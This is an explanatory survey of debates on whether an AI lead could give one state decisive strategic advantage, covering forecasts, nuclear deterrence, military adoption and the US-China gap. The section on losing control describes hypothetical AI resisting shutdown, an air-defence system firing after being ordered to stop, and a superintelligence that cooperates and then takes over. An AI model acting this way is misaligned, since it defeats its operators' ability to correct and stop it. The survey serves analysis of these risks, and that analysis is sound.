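# Decisive AI advantage in one state and the gradual loss of human influence in its conflicts

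## What decisive advantage and gradual disempowerment mean

Researchers in international security and artificial intelligence (AI) governance ask whether a lead in AI could let one country overpower the rest, and whether people would still direct what that country does in its conflicts. They use *decisive strategic advantage* to mean a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others. They use *gradual disempowerment* to mean the step-by-step loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces human participation.

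Decisive advantage and gradual disempowerment can each happen without the other. A country might defeat every rival under the close direction of an elected government, or with machines making nearly all the important choices. People could also lose influence over how wars start and end even if no country ever gains a decisive advantage.

In most of this literature, the leading state is the United States and its main rival is China. According to Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China had about 15 percent.

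### How capable AI is, and how capable it may become

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds it. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* notes that neither term has an agreed threshold. Segal sets a higher bar, reserving "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses people in every field. Two forecasters who disagree by a decade may therefore be predicting different levels of ability. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher whom NDTV interviewed, describes AI abilities as "spiky". He considers current systems superintelligent in many parts of mathematics but still lacking some common sense.

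An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Today human experts limit the speed of that research. If AI systems could do all of it, the speed would depend mainly on how good the best available systems were, and each improvement would help produce the next. Many authors call this process recursive self-improvement.

The most direct outside evidence on how near this is comes from a November 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reported that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration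 to AI. Staff who used the strongest internal model believed that it made them about 12 times as productive, though that figure rests on informal polls and interviews. Since the overall pace only about doubled, either the staff overrate the help or the tasks that they speed up are not the ones that hold the research back. People still run the process. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The study also covers only one company, so it does not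 measure the American lead over China.

Forecasts based on this evidence still differ by years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the probability of the pace they now infer from METR's findings at under 4 percent. At the end of 2025, the same group had pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported. The milestones differ,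 but a shift of that size within a year is a reason to treat any single date as uncertain. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Turner expects superintelligence within 12 to 18 months of October 2026. Segal reports that many leaders of AI companies think in terms of three to five years, but stresses that superintelligence "is not a given" and that other researchers are more sceptical.

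### Two definitions of decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "decisive strategic advantage" into the AI debate with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines it as superiority sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives a later definition, taken from forthcoming work by Coates, in which the holder can secure its "preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely.

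Both definitions describe a capacity, which a state may have without ever using it. "Domination" suggests rule over others, but the later wording also fits a state that leaves its rivals' governments in place and wins every dispute it cares about through trade, finance, diplomacy and arms.

The larger difference between the two definitions is whether the advantage must last. If a country had a two-year lead that would let it disarm all its rivals, it would have a decisive strategic advantage for those two years under Bostrom's definition. Under the later definition, it would have one only if it could also make its position last. Some of the disagreement over whether such an advantage is possible comes from this difference. Coates thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to give a lasting advantage, and a reader could accept that conclusion and still worry a good deal about a two-year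 lead.

How long a state's lead lasts may depend on what the state does with it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the government could make its position permanent by using force, or the threat of it, to shut down every other country's AI programme. Bostrom calls the eventual result a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Other proponents of an American lead hope for a negotiated outcome, in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead and then presses the rest to accept limits on the technology. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the worst abuse of the advantage, an attack on another country's survival. A government that refrained from all of this might lose its lead as its rivals caught up.

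A *decisive economic advantage* is a narrower idea. It means an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance, but it does not by itself include the power to disarm anyone. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology to other countries and into everyday use, works against both kinds of lead. It can also happen through theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model.

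### Nuclear retaliation and the motive to strike early

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle to domination by any one state. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect a punishment worse than the gain. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers provide this capability because an attacker would struggle to find them all at once. A *counterforce strike* is an attempt to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them.

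Patell and Guest require the holder of any decisive strategic advantage to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them, and missile defences stop two thirds of the remaining 15. Five warheads still get through, enough to destroy five cities. Patell and Guest think that meeting the requirement would take several demanding technical feats at once. Those who expect AI to deliver such feats point to cyberattacks on an enemy's means of retaliation and to far better missile defence.

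A *preventive attack* is an attack made now to stop another state from becoming stronger later. Strategists distinguish it from a pre-emptive attack, which responds to an attack that seems imminent. The motive for a preventive attack is fear of a future balance of power, so that fear can lead a state to attack even if the weapon it fears would never have worked. Patell and Guest base their argument on the claim that a government might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop American AI if it believed that AI threatened its existence, whether or not the technology could deliver a decisive advantage.

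*Strategic stability* is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees a gain in striking first. Patell and Guest recall that at points in the Cold War, the United States arranged its nuclear forces to favour stability over the capacity to fight and win a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others believe because the state making it could not break it or would suffer for breaking it. Patell and Guest look for credible commitments that the United States could use to reassure its rivals. This is difficult because a state with overwhelming power would have less to fear from breaking its word.

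### Losing control and losing influence

According to an OpenAI employee who writes online as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, some people who warn that humanity may lose control of AI use the phrase as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something milder, like gradual disempowerment.

*Loss of control*, in the strict sense, means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. It can come suddenly, as in the version Amadori and colleagues describe, where a single superintelligent system cooperates at first and then carries out a hostile takeover. A small military example would be an air-defence system that keeps firing after its crew has ordered it to stop and tried to shut it down.

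Gradual disempowerment can happen even when AI systems do everything their operators ask. Imagine a headquarters that adopts a *decision-support system*, software that analyses information and recommends actions to a human decision-maker, such as which targets to strike. In the first months, the officers check every recommendation. Then the enemy's software gets faster, the list of targets grows, and the check shrinks to a few seconds. This happens partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, and partly because the officers fear being slower than the enemy. Some years later, the last officers who could have drawn up the list themselves retire. An off switch would be of little help, because no commander would dare to use it in the middle of a war. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*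 that a similar process could reach whole economies, cultures and states.

The gradual route does not require an intelligence explosion. AI that is only as good as people but cheaper could be enough to displace them. There may also be no visible moment of defeat. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point when AI systems are plainly in charge from an earlier "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice.

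A state's power over its rivals is also different from its people's power over the state. Victory over its rivals might even reduce its people's power. Amadori and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors that AI-driven surveillance "might enable an unshakable totalitarian regime" in a state that gained a monopoly of strategic power. They add that a state which won an AI race might not remain stable internally.

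Calling the United States "the leading state" leaves open whether the president, the generals, the voters or the companies that build the AI systems hold the power within it. Segal describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026 over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while the American military was using Claude in its operations in Iran. In Segal's view, nobody has yet settled whether firms or the state should govern AI.

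### Four positions

Writers hold four main positions. Believers in a decisive advantage expect the leading state to turn AI-driven research into military power that no rival can resist. Sceptics of domination expect AI capabilities to spread to rivals, practical limits to constrain the leading state, or rivals to remain able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Critics of the race argue that pursuing such an advantage makes the leading state less safe, because rivals may attack it and its own developers, in their hurry, may lose control of what they build. Writers on disempowerment argue that people will lose influence over conflicts whichever state leads.

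Amadori and colleagues instead sort expert opinion into three doctrines. The "dominance" doctrine matches the belief in a decisive advantage. The "extinction" doctrine covers everyone who expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence, whether through a sudden takeover or by gradually ceding control. The "replacement" doctrine covers those who expect AI to take over much human work, but not to produce a weapon that lets one actor prevail over all others or a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

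This sorting works well for the question of how powerful AI will become and whether anyone can control it, but less well for war. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years but doubts that it could find every nuclear submarine is a sceptic of domination, yet does not belong under "replacement", whose adherents expect no such radically new capabilities. Critics of the race have no doctrine of their own, since their argument can succeed even if a decisive advantage is impossible, as long as a frightened rival believes it is possible. Amadori and colleagues grant that the boundaries are not sharp and that many experts hedge. The four positions also overlap, because a person can consistently expect both that the leading state will overpower its rivals and that its own citizens will lose their say over how it does so.

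## The case that the leading state will gain overwhelming power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a decisive advantage in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series published in June 2024. OpenAI had dismissed him that April, by his account for showing a safety document to outside experts. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then founded an investment fund for AGI, which he launched alongside the essays. He has a financial stake in the progress he predicts, but he sets out each step of his argument clearly enough for readers to check.

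Once AI systems take over AI research, a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability. The leading state then uses its better AI to do decades of military research in a few years, and the resulting weapons, cyber operations and intelligence arrive before any rival can counter them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this reasoning and adds other arguments.

### How a short lead becomes a large one

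Aschenbrenner starts with AI research because he thinks it is unusually easy to automate. An AI researcher reads papers, thinks of an idea, tests it on a computer and interprets the result, none of which requires a robot or a laboratory. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

Once one such system exists, its owner can run many copies. Aschenbrenner expects the industry to have the equivalent of tens of millions of 2020-era AI chips by 2027. At 2024 prices, he calculates, those chips could produce about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. If a person thinks at 6,000 tokens an hour, that output equals the thinking of nearly 200 million people. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves enough for about 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human researchers at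 a leading company in 2024.

He expects research to go ten times faster rather than a million times, because the AI researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. He calls this the most important bottleneck, but thinks a tenfold speed-up is still possible because they would make fewer errors and choose their experiments better. By his estimate, better methods had been making AI training about three times as efficient every year. At ten times that pace, a decade of progress, or a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, would take one year. He allows that the last parts of the job may take longer to automate, which would delay the speed-up until 2028 and superintelligence until the end of the decade.

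Another objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner replies that progress could still sustain itself unless each tenfold improvement makes the next one more than ten times as hard. He concludes that it doesn't, because efficiency had risen about 100-fold in four years while research staff at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. He admits that this is "napkin math". He also credits researchers with progress that came partly from their growing supply of chips, so he may overstate how productive extra researchers would be.

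If Aschenbrenner is right about the pace, a short lead will matter far more than it does today. When a decade of progress fits into a year, a state that is six months ahead has the equivalent of a five-year lead at the ordinary pace. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns of a "runaway advantage", in which the leader keeps pulling further away. Aschenbrenner's argument does not depend on the gap growing, because a rival that stayed six months behind would still be badly outclassed for those six months, provided that the leader was ready to act during them.

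### From better AI to better weapons

Aschenbrenner supports the military step of his argument with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had time to dig in, so an attacker would normally need three to five times as many troops. The American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers but won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights.

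He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would produce the same gap of 20 to 30 years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later 2026 essay, Amodei suggests that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He imagines AI equivalent to 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence.

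The Gulf War comparison is incomplete because the coalition already had its weapons in service in 1991, whereas a state that leads in research must still build what its AI designs. Aschenbrenner's main answer is that superintelligence would solve robotics, and robot factories would then build more robot factories and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. This depends on extremely fast economic growth, and he concedes that robots might take a few extra years. Since the lead may last only a few years, the state would have to stay ahead while it built its arsenal.

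He also describes a faster route, in which superhuman hacking shuts down a rival's forces before the leader has manufactured anything. Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, as a recent sign of such ability, writing that it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" in 2026 and proved that AI models are now tools of national strategy. That is evidence of a serious threat to banks and infrastructure, but disabling a great power's armed forces is much harder, because a great power guards its most important systems and can repair them.

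Unlike Iraq, a nuclear-armed state that was losing could also resort to nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would likely be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". In his account, better sensors would find mobile launchers and the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces on the ground, and missile defences would stop whatever was left. He cites Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent. That attack used conventional weapons, so a few could get through without causing the destruction that nuclear weapons would.

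Amodei is less certain, saying only that he is not sure the nuclear deterrent would hold and that the stakes are too high to rely on it. Besides the hunt for submarines, he mentions cyberattacks on launch-detection satellites and attempts to manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons. He also suggests that a country might avoid the deterrent altogether by taking over another through AI surveillance and propaganda, because there might never be a clear moment when nuclear retaliation made sense.

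### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

Writers who predict "military dominance" often don't say whether it would extend to a rival's nuclear forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses separate names for dominance that would extend to those forces and dominance that would not.

*Subnuclear dominance* means that a state can project power widely and subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. One example is an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. *Strategic monopoly* means that a state has also upset the nuclear balance, so that it can decide its rivals' fate. Examples include a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals the position of every nuclear submarine, and a missile defence that stops all retaliation.

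If the United States held subnuclear dominance over China, it could expect to win a naval war in the western Pacific and might be able to black out Chinese cities. It could not safely try to overthrow the Chinese government, because a government about to fall has little reason to hold back its nuclear weapons. With a strategic monopoly, the United States would no longer be restrained by that risk. Only a strategic monopoly fits Bostrom's "complete world domination", and the Gulf War is evidence only for subnuclear dominance.

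Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Aschenbrenner about how much power is at stake. They suggest that a country that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. But they advise states against seeking a monopoly, since they expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close to achieving one.

### How Aschenbrenner's forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner attached dates to many of his predictions, so readers have begun to grade them. The grades deserve some caution because *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a review from March, relied on Anthropic's Claude for most of its analysis, and *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) used AI for part of its text.

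His forecasts about the technology itself have been good. The March review found investment and efficiency gains ahead of his predictions, and benchmark results broadly in line with them. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 blog post, Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI would soon master a graduate-level science test. The best model scored 60 percent at the time of the forecast, and a Google model has since reached 94.3 percent. Dubach also credits him with seeing early that electricity, more than chips, would limit the growth of data centres. Revenue grew more slowly than he expected. He had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure in the March review was $60 billion.

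It is too early to tell whether his central date is right. The AI Futures Project now also expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but METR measured an acceleration of only about twofold at Anthropic, and he expects tenfold by 2028.

Aschenbrenner's record on China is mixed. The March review credits him with foreseeing China's progress in making advanced chips and its strength in electricity supply, but finds that he did not foresee how much Chinese developers would innovate on their own. Both reviews say he was wrong to expect that open models, which anyone may download and run, would fall behind. One reader of the March review put the best Chinese open models only three to six months behind the frontier. Another held that China has no frontier developers, only companies that train their models on the outputs of other developers' models. If the first reader is right, the United States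 lacks the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner considers healthy, and his case depends on an intelligence explosion fast enough to make a lead of a few months decisive.

He had also warned that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. One reader of the March review wrote that China had not mounted a state-sponsored cyberattack to steal models or methods. Another mostly agreed, but doubted that enough evidence of espionage would be public by now. The military steps in his argument have not yet been tested, so his good record on benchmarks and power supply is only weak evidence for them.

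### Why democracies should lead

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could lose the race to China. In 2024 he judged that a Chinese AI chip cost only two to three times as much as an Nvidia chip for the same performance, and he noted that over the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He thought China could steal the methods it lacked, and might even reach superintelligence first if it stole a finished automated researcher and ran it with less caution.

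His argument for an American lead therefore rests on what he thinks an authoritarian winner would do. Past dictators needed soldiers and police willing to obey them. A ruler with robotic forces and AI surveillance would not need them, and might stay in power permanently. He also wants the lead for safety, because a country two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure it controlled its AI, which a country only two months ahead would not dare to do.

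He considers a treaty between equals unrealistic. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state could gain overwhelming power by cheating with a secret crash programme. He proposes that the United States first establish its lead and then offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for limits on dangerous uses.

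Amodei proposed a similar "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips and slow its adversaries' access to them. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. The advantage might be only temporary, but he hoped the coalition could make it last and bring about an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

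By 2026 Amodei was writing more about the dangers of such power in democratic hands. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still names the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest worry and still opposes selling China chips or the tools to make them. His second worry is democracies with advanced AI, because a handful of officials could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He would let democracies use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and describes a coalition that the whole world might eventually join. Much of this policy would also benefit Anthropic, which supplies AI to American defence agencies and competes with Chinese developers.

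Advisers in Washington began arguing for a race soon after the 2024 essays. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. He also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who criticised the commission for giving no evidence that China's government was pursuing AGI for a decisive advantage. *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, by the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, says that decisive action could "secure dominance for the next century". It recommends several large government AGI programmes and plans to disrupt hostile AI systems. It mainly draws comparisons with American leadership in electrification and computing, so "dominance" need not mean the power to disarm anyone.

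### How China appears to see the prospect

The nature of the race depends on whether China is trying to win it. Some of the evidence that it is comes from its institutions. SCSP names two Chinese programmes that openly pursue AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It also cites President Xi Jinping's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. But a government can hold such a goal without planning to dominate other countries, and the Beijing Institute describes its aim as safe and controllable AGI.

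Mateusz concluded in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had stated no clear view on whether to seek AI that would give it a decisive advantage. He thinks the party treats AI as one major priority among several and cares most about particular applications. In his view, it wants AI to strengthen China economically, politically and militarily, which he distinguishes from wanting world domination. A reader of *How did Leopold do?* argued in 2026 that a government racing towards AGI would hardly discourage or delay imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, as Beijing had done to help the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

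These are outsiders' inferences about Beijing's intentions, which are weaker evidence than Chinese strategists' own writing would be. They also don't refute most of Aschenbrenner's argument, since he predicted that China would make its full effort only once it had "woken up" to AGI. The United States would risk prompting that effort if it started a crash programme of its own.

### What the argument depends on

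Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one: that some AI system could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the cost, that having it would be good for the United States, and that racing for it would be the best American policy even after rivals had reacted. A person could accept the first two and reject the others.

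The claim that the United States could succeed in practice itself depends on several further conditions. Confidence in each is compatible with doubt about the whole: if six independent conditions each had an 80 percent chance of holding, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time. In reality they are not independent, since a very fast intelligence explosion would make several of them more likely at once. The conditions are these:

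1. AI systems can do nearly all AI research, and a shortage of chips for experiments slows them only moderately.
2. The leading state keeps its methods and models out of its rivals' hands for as long as it needs the lead.
3. It turns new designs into working weapons before a rival catches up, or wins by cyber operations that need little manufacturing.
4. Its government is willing to use the advantage while it lasts.
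5. No rival cripples its AI programme or goes to war in time to stop it.
6. For a strategic monopoly, it can also prevent nuclear retaliation or make retaliation useless.

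## The case that an AI lead will fall short of domination

Sceptics can accept that AI will soon do most AI research and still doubt most of what Aschenbrenner expects to follow. They think a state that had built a very capable model would still need a long time to become able to defeat its rival, and that the American lead is too short to allow for this.

### From AGI to power

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former national security official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, identifies five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. He argues that AGI would not turn into dominance by itself. A state that used AGI to build offensive cyber tools, one of the uses that worries Stokes, would still have to get them into its rival's networks, keep them hidden until a crisis and use them before the rival repaired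 the flaws. It would then have to win a concession from a government that the attack might have angered more than weakened.

Stokes describes four phases of the competition, beginning with neither state having AGI and ending with both having it. A decisive advantage seems most likely while only one state has AGI. If that period lasts only a few months, the leader has little time to build anything. The lagging state may also use that time to interfere. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes considers sabotage, cyberattacks and, as the most dangerous option, bombing.

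A lagging state that built its own AGI would not necessarily restore the balance. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that no single threshold of superintelligence gives a state supremacy, and that the size of the gap in capabilities matters more. China could build AGI and still be hopelessly behind, or it could come second at every stage and stay close enough to be safe. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, sees both possibilities in the history of nuclear weapons. The race for the atomic bomb mattered in the Second World War, but he finds it less clear that coming second, third or even fourth made as much difference during the Cold War.

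### How opponents adapt

Alex Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, considers two advantages that AGI might bring in war, better decisions and faster ones, and finds limits on both. His essay for the university's Perry World House, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, takes no position on when AGI will arrive.

A competent enemy can limit the value of better decisions by being unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random will on average win a third of the games, lose a third and draw a third, however clever the opponent. Commanders do something similar when they vary where and how they fight. Weisiger's main example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, when the Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and moved forces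 towards the Ardennes, they could have encircled the attackers. In Weisiger's view, AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed. He also expects early military AI to have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

Unpredictability only stops an enemy from guessing a plan, though. If AI gives one side far more drones or far better sensors, the other can be perfectly unpredictable and still lose. Weisiger answers that defenders have other protections. Because modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, armies disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time. AGI might find the way through such defences that minimises the attacker's losses, but he thinks those losses would still be heavy.

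Weisiger thinks cyberwar is where AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin. Even so, he notes that Russia has every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and has not disabled Ukrainian society. States also air gap critical systems, keeping them physically disconnected from outside networks, and he knows of no reliable way for AGI to get around this. Attackers have occasionally crossed air gaps, as when the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. But Natanz was one site, and an attacker trying to disarm a great power would have to succeed at many sites at about the same time.

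Weisiger grants that AGI might direct drone swarms that overwhelm local defences, or let one side see the whole battlefield. But he points to Ukraine, where each innovation has prompted countermeasures. As drones became more important, both armies invested in targeted jamming and simple netting. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target for the other, and in a war between equals no system reliably survives for long. An army that relied on AI-controlled machines would have to replace them constantly, so its factories would limit what its AI could achieve.

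Aschenbrenner's main precedent, the 1991 Gulf War, is compatible with this account. Weisiger agrees that an elite military can crush an unprepared one, citing the later Iraq War, and he expects AI to widen that gap. He expects real but smaller gains against another advanced military, partly because armies will get many of the benefits of speed from AI well short of AGI. He adds that AI would help defenders by making well-supplied positions that used it even harder to attack.

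Ukraine is weaker evidence about a war in which one side is far ahead. Russia and Ukraine have been close enough in technology to copy and counter each other for years. Weisiger is also writing about AGI, whereas Aschenbrenner bases his military predictions on superintelligence. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner accepts that a state can fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere. He denies that this would work against superintelligence, which he expects to improve every kind of weapon at once. A countermeasure developed in six months, which is quick today, would be useless if the attacker's weapons changed every month.

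A state that fears falling behind can start preparing its defences early. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two RAND researchers, propose this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The country would prepare countermeasures and make itself resilient enough to withstand a rival's AGI, rather than rely entirely on reaching AGI first. If such preparations work, the first state to reach AGI gains less from its lead.

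Weisiger's last argument concerns what a state can do with a victory. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, and not for lack of military strength. He also doubts that any message, however well AI composed it, could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. People who suspected that friendly messages were AGI propaganda might resist even harder. This argument directly challenges Amodei's suggestion that a country could take over another through surveillance and propaganda. It is weaker against the idea of decisive advantage in general, because a state that could wreck its rivals' economies at will might get what it wanted without governing anyone. Weisiger holds that nuclear weapons would still protect a nuclear-armed state's core interests.

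### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese developers have taken seven months on average to match the best American score, with a range of four to 14 months.

A more recent Epoch AI comparison has found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed models, whose weights their developers do not release. Chinese companies release many of the strong open-weight models and the leading American companies prefer closed ones, so the lag gives a rough idea of China's position. It does not measure the gap between the countries, because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

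Other estimates are lower. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero Stanford report shows* (2026). In March 2026, Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent. Stanford also found that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas no Chinese model has ever led on Epoch's index. The two organisations must therefore be measuring different things. Converting a 2.7 percent lead into months would also require knowing how quickly scores rise.

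Even an estimate of the lead in months depends on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that developers release models at intervals and rarely reach exactly the same score. Comparing a Chinese model with the next American model above it therefore gives a different answer from comparing it with the next one below. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

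All these comparisons omit unreleased models. Carlos Perez, an intelligence director at the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that the real gap may be smaller or larger because China also runs models it has not released. American companies keep unreleased models too. The comparisons also leave out how many copies of a model each country can run. The United States had about five times China's computing capacity in May 2025, so it could run many more copies even if both countries had equally good models. That difference is important to people who believe in a decisive advantage, because they expect the leading state to use millions of copies for research.

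A short gap could also lengthen. Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes campaigns that gain unauthorised access to American models in order to distil them as a way around China's shortage of chips. Anthropic has argued that if the United States and its allies stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls, they might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures. The measures also might not secure such a lead, since Chinese developers have found ways to use less computing power. Kyle Chan's written testimony to the House Select Committee on China describes models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and new designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that greatly reduce memory and computing requirements.

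### How long armed forces take to adopt AI

The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces need years to absorb AI and gain an advantage in battle from it. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official whom it interviewed, thinks that the Pentagon has enough AI technology but struggles to turn prototypes into systems that troops trust. The Pentagon needs clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may authorise what, and people who answer for the results. It also has to connect AI to older systems not designed for it.

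Communications are a further obstacle, because most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly try to cut. OpenAI supplies its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build them into weapons or field equipment. In March 2026 the US Army announced Project ARIA, which aims to develop AI that works when communications fail, but the project is at an early stage.

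A lead survives if both sides take equally long to adopt new models. If the American and Chinese armed forces each took three years to adopt a new model, the United States would still field each capability seven months earlier. The sceptics' argument is stronger when the leader is slower to adopt. If China trailed by seven months in models but put them into service a year faster, its forces would be five months ahead. In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, Alvin Graylin argues that the United States may well be slower. Its military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and a model, whereas China's government reviews models before their public release, which he says speeds up deployment.

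Armed forces can adopt some kinds of AI faster than others. Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth $200 million in July 2025, and by early 2026 the American military was using Claude for its operations in Iran. That took only months because software for sorting intelligence or planning operations can run on existing computers. Adding AI to a missile or a fleet of drones requires new hardware, tests and training. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* concludes that AGI could produce a strategic surprise only if a state integrated it into its military capabilities. The delay in adoption is therefore a strong argument against a rapid victory with new weapons, but a weaker one against a sudden advantage in cyber operations or intelligence.

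### Invention and diffusion

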